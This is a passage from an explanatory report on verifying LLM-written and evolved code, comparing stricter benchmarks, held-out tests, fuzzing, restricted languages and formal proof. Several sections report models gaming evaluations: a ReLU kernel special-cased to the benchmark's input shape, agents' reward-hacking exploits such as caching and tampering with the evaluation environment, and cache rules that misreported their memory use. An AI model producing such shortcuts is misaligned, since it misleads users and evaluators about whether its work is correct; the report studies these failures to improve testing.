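*KernelBench-Verified* keeps each problem's size fixed and changes the input values. Seven LLMs each wrote five kernels per problem from a single prompt, without feedback or evolutionary search, and the fastest correct kernel counted. Besides passing the usual check, each kernel had to pass with its inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model wrote a kernel that passed the usual check but failed at least one of these tests.

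The most extreme case was a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 with a measured speed-up of 374 times. KernelBench's prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, which shows that they are all positive, and ReLU doesn't change positive numbers. The kernel returns the input unchanged if it has exactly the benchmark's shape, and otherwise computes ReLU. Tests at other sizes would therefore pass, but the output would be wrong for any input of the original size that contains a negative number.

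Other kernels failed because of ordinary numerical mistakes. One needed the variance of a group of numbers and calculated it as

mean(*x*²) − (mean(*x*))².

This formula is mathematically correct, but it can lose most of its accuracy when the two terms are nearly equal. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the usual inputs and 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

After these tests, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Two LLMs reviewed their code, and both flagged the same six. A manual review found that two of the six were legitimate. Their loops had fixed lengths of 64 channels or 128 features, the sizes used in the benchmark. Fixed lengths let a compiler write out every step of a loop and keep the values in the GPU's fastest memory, which helped one of the kernels run 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

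The review classed the other four as shortcuts:

- A kernel for an average loss paired each prediction with the wrong target. The average ran over about a billion random entries, so it hardly changed.
- A running product stopped as soon as it reached zero.
- A normalisation step used a constant that happened to be right for the test data.
- A neural network started from zeros where the original started from random values.

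The researchers then removed the test inputs and their exact sizes from the prompts for these four problems and asked for new kernels. None of the shortcuts reappeared. This suggests the models had relied on those details, but nobody tried the change on the other problems. Removing the details would also protect an evolutionary search less well, because the search can still pick up information about the tests from its scores.

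The count of four could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the running product is correct for all finite numbers, since zero times any finite number is zero. It goes wrong only if an infinity or a NaN comes later in the list. However, its speed depends on the test data, because random numbers between 0 and 1 bring the product down to zero within about 150 of the 32,768 steps. The count could be too low because the two LLMs disagreed about 42 more kernels. *KernelBench-Verified* describes eight of these as incorrect simplifications whose outputs stayed within the tolerance, but does not include them in the count.

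The stricter tests affected speed much less than the choice of baseline did. GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from letting PyTorch use TF32, a faster mode for matrix multiplication that recent Nvidia GPUs support. Of the model's correct kernels, 28% used more memory than PyTorch did.

### Exploits in agents' submissions

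*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) contains 235 problems taken from 124 AI models, most of them in about 16 sizes. To produce strong baselines, the researchers ran LLM agents in rounds, and the agents in each new round could start from any valid solution found earlier. This resembles evolutionary search because programs build on earlier programs, but the agents themselves chose which ones to reuse.

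The evaluator flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking (evaluator exploits). Lin and colleagues sort the exploits into three categories: concurrency, caching earlier results, and manipulating the evaluation environment. The agents also found loopholes in the wording of some problems, which the researchers removed from the benchmark.

This figure isn't comparable with the 56.4% from the contract-grade verifier. It counts attempts to mislead the evaluator, and a kernel can be wrong without any such attempt. It also covers every submission, most of which would never have become baselines. The true rate could be higher if new kinds of exploit went unnoticed, or lower if an LLM reviewing the code flagged legitimate kernels.

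SOL-ExecBench also has a check that doesn't depend on the kernel's output. It estimates the shortest time in which the hardware could do the work:

*T*_min = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes ÷ bytes per second).

Any kernel that beats this time is examined more closely. The ReLU shortcut would easily fail such a check. Its input has 1.6 billion 32-bit numbers, so reading them and writing the results moves 12.9 gigabytes. The GPU used in *KernelBench-Verified* can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A genuine 374-fold speed-up would be possible only if PyTorch took at least a second.

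A kernel that runs faster than the estimated minimum time can still be correct, because the estimate assumes that the work is necessary. In three KernelBench problems, the PyTorch code always returns zero. GPT-5.5 wrote kernels that return zeros directly, and they ran between 34 and 235 times as fast as the PyTorch code. These kernels are correct for every input, but their speed doesn't show whether the model can write fast code, so *KernelBench-Verified* excludes the problems.

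### Evolved kernels at unseen sizes

*Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) tests whether evolved kernels work at sizes the search never used. The benchmark has ten scientific tasks for Apple's GPUs. In each round of the search, an LLM rewrites the best program so far, and the new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher. A program scores zero if its output is wrong at any of three sizes. After the search ends, Gallego runs the best program once at a fourth size.

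Three LLMs each ran one search per task, usually for ten rounds. The table shows the winner's speed-up over the base program for five of the tasks, first at the sizes used in the search and then at the unseen size.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10.6, then wrong output | 10.7, then 17.6 | 7.2, then 18.6 |
| 3D Fourier transform | 1.03, then 1.12 | 1.19, then 1.20 | 2.95, then 0.23 |
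| Plasma equilibrium | 1.89, then 2.05 | 2.89, then 2.91 | 1.93, then 1.86 |
| Gravity between bodies | 2.83, then 1.24 | 2.00, then 1.50 | 2.19, then 1.37 |
| Molecular dynamics | 1.77, then 1.24 | 1.98, then 1.87 | 1.62, then 1.34 |

The sampling program draws random points in *d* dimensions. The search used *d* = 8, 16 and 32, and the unseen value was 24. Claude's program has a fast routine for small *d* and uses its routine for 32 for any value it doesn't handle separately. At *d* = 24, this routine treats 24 entries of data as if there were 32, so the spread of the points is about ten standard deviations from the correct value. Gemini's and GPT-5.5's programs both have a general routine for other values of *d*, and GPT-5.5's also has a fast routine for 24.

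GPT-5.5's Fourier transform returns the right answer at the unseen size but takes more than four times as long as the base program. It has fast routines for cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128. For any other size *N*, it falls back on a direct method that takes about *N*² steps, where the base program takes about *N* × log₂ *N*. With *N* = 256, that is 32 times as many. If the program's guard had sent other sizes to the base program instead, it would have kept its gain on the three small sizes and lost almost nothing on larger ones.

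Small differences in these results mean little. On a heat-flow task, neither Claude nor GPT-5.5 improved on the base program, so in both cases the base program was compared with itself. The speed-up at the unseen size should therefore have been 1, but the measured values were 0.86 and 0.82. Noise of this size could explain some of the gaps in the table, but not a fall from 2.95 to 0.23.

Most of the large gains carried over at least partly to the unseen sizes, and only one of the 30 winners returned wrong results. However, this is a mild test, because for every task except the Fourier transform, the unseen size lay between two sizes that the search had used. The Fourier transform was tested beyond the largest size used in the search, and that test produced the worst slowdown in the study.

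### Rendering other scenes

For some kernels, the content of the input matters as well as its size. 3D Gaussian splatting draws a scene from many coloured, semi-transparent blobs, and scenes differ in how many blobs overlap at each point of the image. In *LLM-Powered Code Analysis and Optimization for Gaussian Splatting Kernels*, Hu and Zhou (2025) used four LLMs and OpenEvolve to speed up three versions of the rendering code.

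With one prompt and no evolutionary search, GPT-5 cut the time to render a scene of a room from 4.71 milliseconds to 3.76. When Hu and Zhou also supplied detailed performance measurements, the improvement on a standard collection of scenes was 42% at best and 38% on average. Their own hand-optimised version reached 48% at best and 39% on average. In both cases the average gain is close to the best, which suggests that the gains didn't depend on a single favourable scene.

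They still warn that LLMs can fit the code too closely to one input. One rewrite, for example, was faster than the original only if a loop ran many times. They recommend using feedback from several scenes when consistent performance is needed.

Correctness was a bigger problem on code that experts had already optimised. In one such program, GPT-5 found a faster way for a group of GPU threads to share information, but it works only for certain group sizes. GPT-5 also removed an inner loop as redundant, which sharply reduced image quality. After Hu and Zhou restored the loop by hand, the program was 6% faster than the experts' version. The other three LLMs failed to produce a working version of that program. These were also single attempts, so they show what kind of mistakes an LLM can introduce into an evolutionary search, but not how many the search would filter out.

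### Do strict tests ask for too much?

Someone who uses one of the rejected kernels every day without trouble might object that these tests demand things nobody needs. The studies disagree about what a kernel should have to do. Shah and Shrestha count a kernel as faulty if it works at only one size, while *KernelBench-Verified* treats fixed sizes as normal engineering and deliberately doesn't test others. The studies also disagree about NaN handling, which accounts for more failures in the contract-grade verifier than any other requirement. *KernelBench-Verified* calls most NaN differences arguable and doesn't count them as shortcuts.

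NaNs are a useful warning when training a model. Shah and Shrestha's own kernels produced them twice during development, once because an exponent became too large and once because a value that should have shrunk kept growing. They found both bugs because the NaNs appeared in the results. If their kernels had turned each NaN into an ordinary number, training would have continued on bad data. A company that runs a finished model and checks its inputs first may never see a NaN, in which case it loses nothing by using a kernel that ignores them.

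Most applications don't need another requirement, identical output on repeated runs. GPUs often add numbers in a different order each time, so the rounding varies. Engineers trying to reproduce a bug may need identical results.

A kernel can reasonably support only fixed sizes if its users know the limits. The two kernels that *KernelBench-Verified* accepts are correct for the benchmark, but if they receive more than 64 channels or 128 features, they silently ignore the rest. In one of the two problems, the original model defaults to 512 features, while the benchmark uses 128. Someone who copied this kernel into the original model would get wrong results without an error message. The contract-grade verifier also fails kernels that stop with an error at unsupported sizes, although Veit's contracts allow kernels to do so.

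The reply also doesn't apply to kernels that overwrite their previous result or return negative numbers from ReLU, because they give wrong results on ordinary inputs at the sizes they were written for. The 1,487 rejected kernels include some with bugs like these and others that are adequate for some users, so the total isn't a bug rate for any particular use.

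## Ways to get stronger evidence of correctness

An engineer who doesn't yet trust an evolved program can test it on more inputs, restrict what the search may write, check each answer before using it, or prove the program correct. These methods are listed roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest. The block-sum program, which ignores any numbers left over after the last full block of 32, shows how they differ.

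### Held-out workloads

The simplest step is to set some inputs aside before the search and run the winning program on them once. If the engineer draws these inputs at random from the same source as future ones, the result is a fair estimate of how the program will do on that source. The test takes almost no extra work once the inputs are collected. But if the engineer adjusts the search after a poor result and tests the next winner on the same inputs, they have started to select programs for doing well on those inputs, and they need a fresh set.

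Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) built this separation into their experiment in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*. They had a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, write programs for the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT). A SAT formula combines true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT, and a *solver* must find values that make the whole formula true or show that none exist. Engineers translate many practical problems into SAT, such as checking whether two circuits do the same thing.

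Green and colleagues had an agent develop each new solver for only one of 189 families of formulas, grouped by common origin. The agent received 80% of the family's formulas. A server also scored each solver on the other 20% but never sent those scores to the agent, and the researchers chose the final solver using only its score on the agent's formulas. They also cut off broad internet access because the agent might have found the hidden formulas online. The agent revised one solver at a time instead of evolving a population, but the same separation works for an evolutionary search.

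The score was the average running time, with a penalty of twice the time limit for each unsolved formula. Across all the solvers the agents submitted, the median ratio between the held-out score and the score on the agent's formulas was 1.01, so most gains carried over. The worst exception was a family of 11 graph-colouring formulas. One of them had its variables renamed and its parts reordered, and it happened to be in the held-out set, so the agent had never seen one like it. The specialised solver scored about 10,000 times worse than the best general solver on the held-out formulas, but 14 times better when the reordered formula was excluded.

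The test caught this weakness only because the family happened to include a reordered formula. Similarly, held-out arrays expose the flaw in the block-sum program only if some have lengths that aren't multiples of 32. If every array in a workload has 1,024 numbers, the program passes even when an engineer sets aside a fifth of the arrays for testing.

### Property-based and metamorphic tests

In *property-based testing*, an engineer states a property that every correct output must have, and a tool generates inputs to look for one that violates it. For the warehouse's sorting function, the output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the same stock levels as the input. A tool that includes negative numbers soon finds a list on which the counting program fails. Many tools then simplify the failing input, which often makes the mistake obvious. Here the simplified input might be a list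 containing only −1, for which the program returns 999.

Some tasks have no property that is easy to check on a single output. *Metamorphic testing* instead compares the outputs for related inputs. For example, appending a 5 to an array should raise its sum by 5. The block-sum program returns 1,024 for an array of 1,024 ones, and it still returns 1,024 after the tester appends a 5. The tester can therefore detect the fault without a reference program, even when starting from an array of the usual length.

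Whether a test exposes a bug depends on the relation it checks. Doubling every number should double the sum, and the block-sum program passes that test at every length because it drops the same positions both times. These tests also check only that the outputs are consistent with each other, so a program that always returned the correct sum plus 1 would pass the appending test.

These tests run quickly, but someone who understands the task has to think of the properties. This is harder for heuristics than for exact calculations. Renaming identical GPUs, for example, shouldn't change how well a load balancer spreads the work. But a reasonable heuristic can produce a worse balance when it gets an extra GPU, so a test that rules this out would be a mistake, even though the rule seems equally natural.

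### Differential fuzzing

If the search started from a working program, a tester can use that program as the reference in differential tests. *Differential fuzzing* runs these tests on large numbers of automatically generated inputs.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, applied differential fuzzing to refactorings, which are rewrites that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged. They asked each of six LLMs to rewrite the same 364 Python programs from three benchmarks, once to make each program faster and once to make it simpler. They told the LLMs to return a program unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely.

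Dristi and Dwyer removed rewrites that failed to compile or timed out, which left 3,538. They ran each remaining rewrite and its original on 2,000 generated inputs for single functions and 1,000 for complete programs, and counted the rewrite as non-equivalent if any output differed. The non-equivalence rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Mistral's Codestral.

| Benchmark | Average tests per problem | Rewrites analysed | Non-equivalent | Non-equivalent but passed every existing test |
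|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 |

The benchmarks' own tests missed 202 of the 933 non-equivalent rewrites, or about 22%. APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its tests missed a similar share. The extra tests may mostly repeat the others, or the mistakes could be harder to catch because APPS programs are more complex.

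The share of accepted programs that are wrong is a more useful figure for someone choosing an evaluator. If all 2,605 rewrites without a mismatch passed the benchmarks' tests, then 2,807 rewrites passed, and 7% of those were non-equivalent. These were single attempts by models that are now old, and nobody selected the fastest rewrites, so the rate for winners of an evolutionary search could be higher or lower.

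The count of 933 has errors in both directions. A rewrite with no mismatch in 2,000 inputs may still differ on another input, and exact comparison counts a rewrite as non-equivalent if it returns a different but equally valid answer.

Fuzzing mostly takes computing time, but it also requires rules for which inputs are valid. In this study, those rules came from earlier work in which GPT-4 inferred them and people checked them. A mistake in the rules can hide a bug. For example, the fuzzer soon exposes the block-sum program if the rules allow any length from 1 to 1,024, but never does if someone infers from the benchmark that the length is always 1,024.

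Random inputs also rarely trigger an isolated failure. If a program fails for just one of the 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit number, the chance that 2,000 random values include it is about one in two million. Tools such as *AIChilles* improve the odds by steering the search towards inputs on which the two programs differ most. They can run inside the evolutionary loop as well as after it.

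### Restricting what the model may write

All these tests check for faults after the model has written the code. An engineer can also make certain faults impossible by giving the model less to write. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) arrived at this approach in *VULCAN* after an ordinary evolutionary search went wrong.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote rules for choosing which object to discard when a cache (a small, fast store) is full. After 50 rounds, the search had produced rules that appeared to beat the simple policy of discarding the oldest object, but part of the improvement was false. A rule can keep records about each object, such as how often users have requested it, and these records also take up space. The rules reported using 16 bytes per object but used up to 40.

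Suppose a cache has room for 1,000,000 bytes and each object takes up 100 bytes. With another 40 bytes of records per object, 7,142 objects fit. If the rule reports only 16 of those 40 bytes, the simulator admits 8,620 objects. The cache then finds more of the requested objects, but only because it holds 21% more objects than it has room for.

The size of the false gain is unclear. The main text of *VULCAN* attributes the misreporting to several rules, including the best one, but the appendix attributes it to all 50. The appendix gives an apparent improvement of 3% to 5.1%, while the main text gives 1.2% to 13.66% after the researchers corrected the reports by hand. These ranges are inconsistent with a simple before-and-after comparison.

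A more capable coding agent avoided this loophole but made other mistakes. One of its ten rules could free the same memory twice, which can crash a program or corrupt its data. The simulator has two ways to remove an object, and the evaluator used only one, so the faulty code never ran.

In response, Dwivedula and colleagues built Vulcan, which limits the model to writing small decision functions. One kind scores each candidate so that the system can rank them, for example to choose which object to discard. The other kind returns a single number, such as how many servers to run. Engineers write the code that collects the data, keeps the records and carries out the decision. The model can request ready-made statistics, such as moving averages, but it can't manage the underlying records, so it can't misreport their size.

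The model has to write these functions in Anvil, a small language without pointers, arrays, memory allocation, recursion or unlimited loops. A compiler checks each function in less than a second and rejects anything not written in Anvil. For all inputs, every program it accepts is free of memory errors, doesn't keep using more memory over time, and eventually stops, provided the same is true of the library functions it calls.

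The restriction took 62 to 104 lines of code per task to set up, and it didn't make the results much worse. One task was to decide when a job with a deadline should use spot instances, the cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back. Vulcan's rule saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with a simple policy, while a rule from an unrestricted OpenEvolve search saved $4.31. The search cost $11 in model calls and took two and a half hours. When the rule also had to choose between regions, Vulcan saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search.

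A restriction can also be too tight. In an earlier version of the cache experiment, a standard policy picked eight objects and the model's function could only choose among them. None of the resulting rules had safety errors, but the best one improved on the oldest-first policy by only 0.05% to 7.76%, almost the same improvement as a standard policy that discards the least recently used object.

Anvil's guarantees don't cover the quality of a decision, so they hold even for a function that always discards the most popular object. The engineer has to restrict the part of the program where mistakes matter most. For the block-sum program, that means writing the loop over the array and the handling of leftover numbers by hand, and letting the search change only the code that adds up 32 numbers. The search could then no longer drop the leftover numbers, though it could still get the sum of a block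 wrong.

### Checking each answer at run time

People don't have to trust a program if they can check every answer before using it, and SAT is well suited to this. If a solver finds values that should make a formula true, a checker substitutes them into the formula to confirm that they do. If the solver concludes that no such values exist, it has to write a proof, which a small program checks step by step. Green and colleagues used checkers that other researchers had formally proved correct.

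The specialised solver scored better on 121 of the 189 families than whichever of four recent competition winners did best on that family. On average, it improved the score by a factor of 12 excluding the time spent checking, and by a factor of 5 including it. Each agent run cost $37 on average, and each family had three runs, so each selected solver cost roughly $110.

Checking can cancel the gain. On one family, the specialised solver scored 917 times better than the general one when checking time was excluded, but 3.6 times worse when it was included, because its proofs were quick to write but slow to check. An evaluator that ignored checking time would have rewarded this.

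When Green and colleagues ran the solvers on families they weren't written for, the checkers caught a bug in one solver, which read each line of a formula in 64-kilobyte pieces. If a minus sign fell at the end of a piece, the solver lost it and read "not *x*" as "*x*". Few testers would think to try such an input, but the checker rejected the wrong answer without anyone having to predict the cause. Six other rejections were false alarms, which waste time but don't let wrong answers through. They came from a bug in a tool that prepares proofs for the checker.

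If an answer fails the check, the system can run P. Suppose P takes time *t*, the variant takes *t*′, the checker takes *c*, and the variant fails on a share *f* of inputs. The average time is

*t*′ + *c* + *f* × *t*.

If P takes 100 seconds, the variant and the checker take 10 seconds each, and 5% of answers fail the check, the system takes 25 seconds on average, which is four times as fast as P. If P and the checker are correct, the system never returns a wrong answer. The variant needs a time limit in case it never finishes.

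About 97% of the specialised SAT solvers contain some check that the formula has the structure they expect, and most quickly return "unknown" on formulas from other families. If the check lets through an unsuitable formula, the proof checker still catches any wrong answer.

CHECKMATE, the tool introduced in *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code*, extends this approach to other planning problems. An engineer describes in a formal language what makes a solution valid, but not how to find one. An existing solver then checks the outputs of the programs that OpenEvolve produces, and CHECKMATE sends any violated rules back to the LLM. The same check can run on each new answer after the search ends.

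The researchers tested the approach on two configuration problems from Siemens and a scheduling problem from the steel company voestalpine, using separate test sets that included much larger cases. They ran the search four times per problem. For one configuration problem and the scheduling problem, the winning programs from all four runs solved every test case, while established solvers solved 28% and 61% respectively within ten minutes. On the harder configuration problem, the winning programs each solved between 82% and 89% of the cases, against 65% for the established solver. Together, these four programs solved every case, so a system could run them in turn until an answer passed the check.

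For the easier configuration problem, the best program needed 0.08 seconds on average, and the check took 3 seconds. That is still practical for a task on which the established solver often ran out of time or memory. However, the check confirms only that an answer is valid, so a poor schedule can still pass. The researchers leave proving the programs themselves correct to future work.

Other tasks don't have a check that is faster than the original program. The simplest way to confirm the sum of an array is to add it up again, which takes as long as running P. An engineer can instead compare the outputs of P and the variant on a random 1% of requests, which limits how long a common fault goes unnoticed but lets individual wrong answers through.

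For the block-sum program, a guard is better, because the fault depends only on the array's length:

```
if n is a multiple of 32:
    return block_sum(array)
else:
    return base_program(array)
```

This is correct for every length, but if all lengths are equally common, only one array in 32 gets the faster code. Using the block sum for the full blocks and P for the numbers left over would let every array of at least 32 numbers benefit.

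### A fast checker for the search and a slow one for the result

If a trusted check takes too long to run on every variant, the search can use a faster check that nobody has proved correct, as long as the final result goes through the trusted one. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes how Google did this in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

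One of the problems is to divide the points of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect any efficient method to exist. Earlier work had shown that it is also NP-hard to guarantee a division with at least 98.83% as many links between groups as the best one. Proofs of this kind depend on a *gadget*, a small network that translates part of a problem already known to be hard into part of the new one. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem without changes to the rest of the proof.

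AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 points, which lowered the figure from 98.83% to 98.7%. Checking such a gadget by brute force is slow, because 19 points can be divided into four groups in 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways. AlphaEvolve therefore also evolved the checker. The new version ran 10,000 times as fast, partly by ruling out whole sets of possibilities at once, which let the search explore much larger gadgets.

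Nagda and colleagues verified the final gadgets with the original brute-force algorithm, so a bug in the fast checker could have made the search miss a good gadget or waste time on a bad one, but it couldn't have put a false result into the theorem. They mention this final check only for the gadgets, not for the networks of up to 163 points that AlphaEvolve found for a related problem.

If the fast check takes one second, the slow one takes almost three hours. That is acceptable for one final gadget, but checking 1,000 candidates one after another would take about four months. The method works because the gadget is a finite object that brute force can check completely.

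### Translation validation

The equivalent of that complete check for a program is a proof that covers every input. *Translation validation* proves that a particular rewrite is correct, so we don't have to trust whatever produced it. Compiler developers invented the technique because compilers constantly rewrite programs and proving a whole compiler correct is extremely difficult. It also suits LLMs that rewrite programs, since they are extremely difficult to prove correct too.

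Alive2 is a well-known example for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. It takes a function before and after an optimisation, turns both versions into logical formulas, and has an automatic solver look for an input on which the new version does something the old one doesn't allow. If the solver finds one, that input shows the developer the bug. If the solver proves that none exists, the rewrite is correct within the limits of the analysis. Sometimes the solver runs out of time before doing either.

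If the old version has undefined behaviour on some input, for example because it reads past the end of an array, the new version may do anything on that input. On all other inputs, the new version may do only what the old version allowed. This one-way comparison is slightly weaker than full equivalence, but it permits optimisations that depend on callers never passing invalid inputs.

Alive2 checks loops for only a limited number of iterations. A similar tool with a limit of eight would still find the fault in the block-sum program, because for an array with one number, P returns that number and the variant returns 0. But it would miss the half-precision total that stops growing at 2,048, because with a list of ones the first error appears only after 2,049 additions.

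Volta and DIRIGO, the tools for GPU kernels, avoid this limit by accepting only code with fixed sizes. They could show that the block-sum program matches P for arrays of 1,024 numbers, at least in exact arithmetic, and that it doesn't for arrays of 1,000. None of these tools can easily handle a large scheduler that uses many data structures.

### Proof against a specification

To cover arrays of every permitted length, an engineer can write a specification and prove that the program meets it. For the block-sum program, where *j* is the number of blocks added so far, the main parts would be:

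```
requires:   n is a multiple of 32
ensures:    result = a[0] + a[1] + ... + a[n-1]
invariant:  after j blocks, total = a[0] + ... + a[32j-1]
```

The *invariant* is a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here, it is that after *j* blocks, the total is the sum of the first 32*j* numbers. It is true at the start, when the total is 0. If it is true after *j* blocks, it is true after *j* + 1, because the next block adds the next 32 numbers. When the loop ends, *j* is *n*/32 rounded down. Because *n* is a multiple of 32, 32*j* equals *n*, and the total includes the whole array. This last step fails if the engineer deletes the requirement that *n* be a multiple of 32.

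Such a proof covers infinitely many arrays, which testing cannot do. It applies only if callers respect the precondition, which the guard from the previous example can enforce. This version also assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding errors or totals too large to store.

*AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of proof with evolutionary search. An LLM writes both a C program and its specification from a description in plain language. Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code, turns the two into logical statements that automatic provers try to prove. A program gets one point for passing Frama-C's basic checks and another if the provers prove every statement. The LLM then combines pairs of high-scoring programs and uses Frama-C's error reports to revise some of the results.

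With the best LLM tested, AutoICE produced verified code in 90.36% of attempts on a set of 56 small tasks, compared with 85.36% for the best competing method. But a program's score does not depend on whether the specification matches the original request. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the absolute value of a number, and the LLM specifies only that the result is never negative. A function that always returns 0 meets this specification and would get full marks.

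AutoICE prompts the LLM to keep the specification consistent with the request, but selection could still favour weak specifications because they are easier to prove. Someone therefore has to read or write the specification before relying on the proof. This usually takes less work than reviewing the program, since a specification can leave out how the program reaches its result.

In *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation*, Samplawski and Cobb (2026) supplied the specification themselves. They wanted to connect a pulse oximeter, which measures heart rate and blood oxygen, to a network of medical devices that uses a different data format. ShinkaEvolve generated programs to translate the data, and the theorem prover PVS tried to prove that each program would turn every valid reading into a record in the required format. A program scored 1 if the proof succeeded and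 0 otherwise.

All ten runs found a verified program. On average, a run found its first one after ten minutes and $0.18 in model calls. Checking the proofs took little time compared with generating the programs, so checking them in every round was practical for a task of this size. A separate tool then turned the verified program into C code, and anyone relying on the result has to trust that tool too.

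The theorem guarantees that the record has the right format, but not that it contains the right measurement, which a hospital also needs. The field for blood oxygen can hold any number, so the theorem would still hold if a program put the heart rate there or always reported 98%. The device's format also allows an oxygen value of 127, apparently as a code for a missing reading, and the theorem would still hold if a program recorded it as 127%.

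The required record also includes a patient ID and a time, which aren't in the device's data. The translation program can therefore only fill these fields with placeholder text, and the theorem holds whatever that text is. Another part of the system may replace the placeholders later, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

All ten runs ended with essentially the same translation. Samplawski and Cobb attribute this to the theorem, which they think allows only one valid solution. But programs that report the wrong number would also satisfy the theorem, so the runs probably agreed more because the LLMs could tell from the field names what belonged where. A stronger specification would require the oxygen value in the record to equal the one from the device, and would define how to handle a reading of 127.

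Even a complete specification of the output may not limit running time or memory, so the sorting program that fills an *n*-by-*n* table would meet it. A proof that a program eventually stops, such as the one Anvil provides, helps only a little. Three nested loops of a million steps each always finish, but at a billion steps per second they take more than 30 years. An engineer who has proved a variant correct still has to measure its time and memory on large inputs, or set fixed limits and run P instead when the variant exceeds them.
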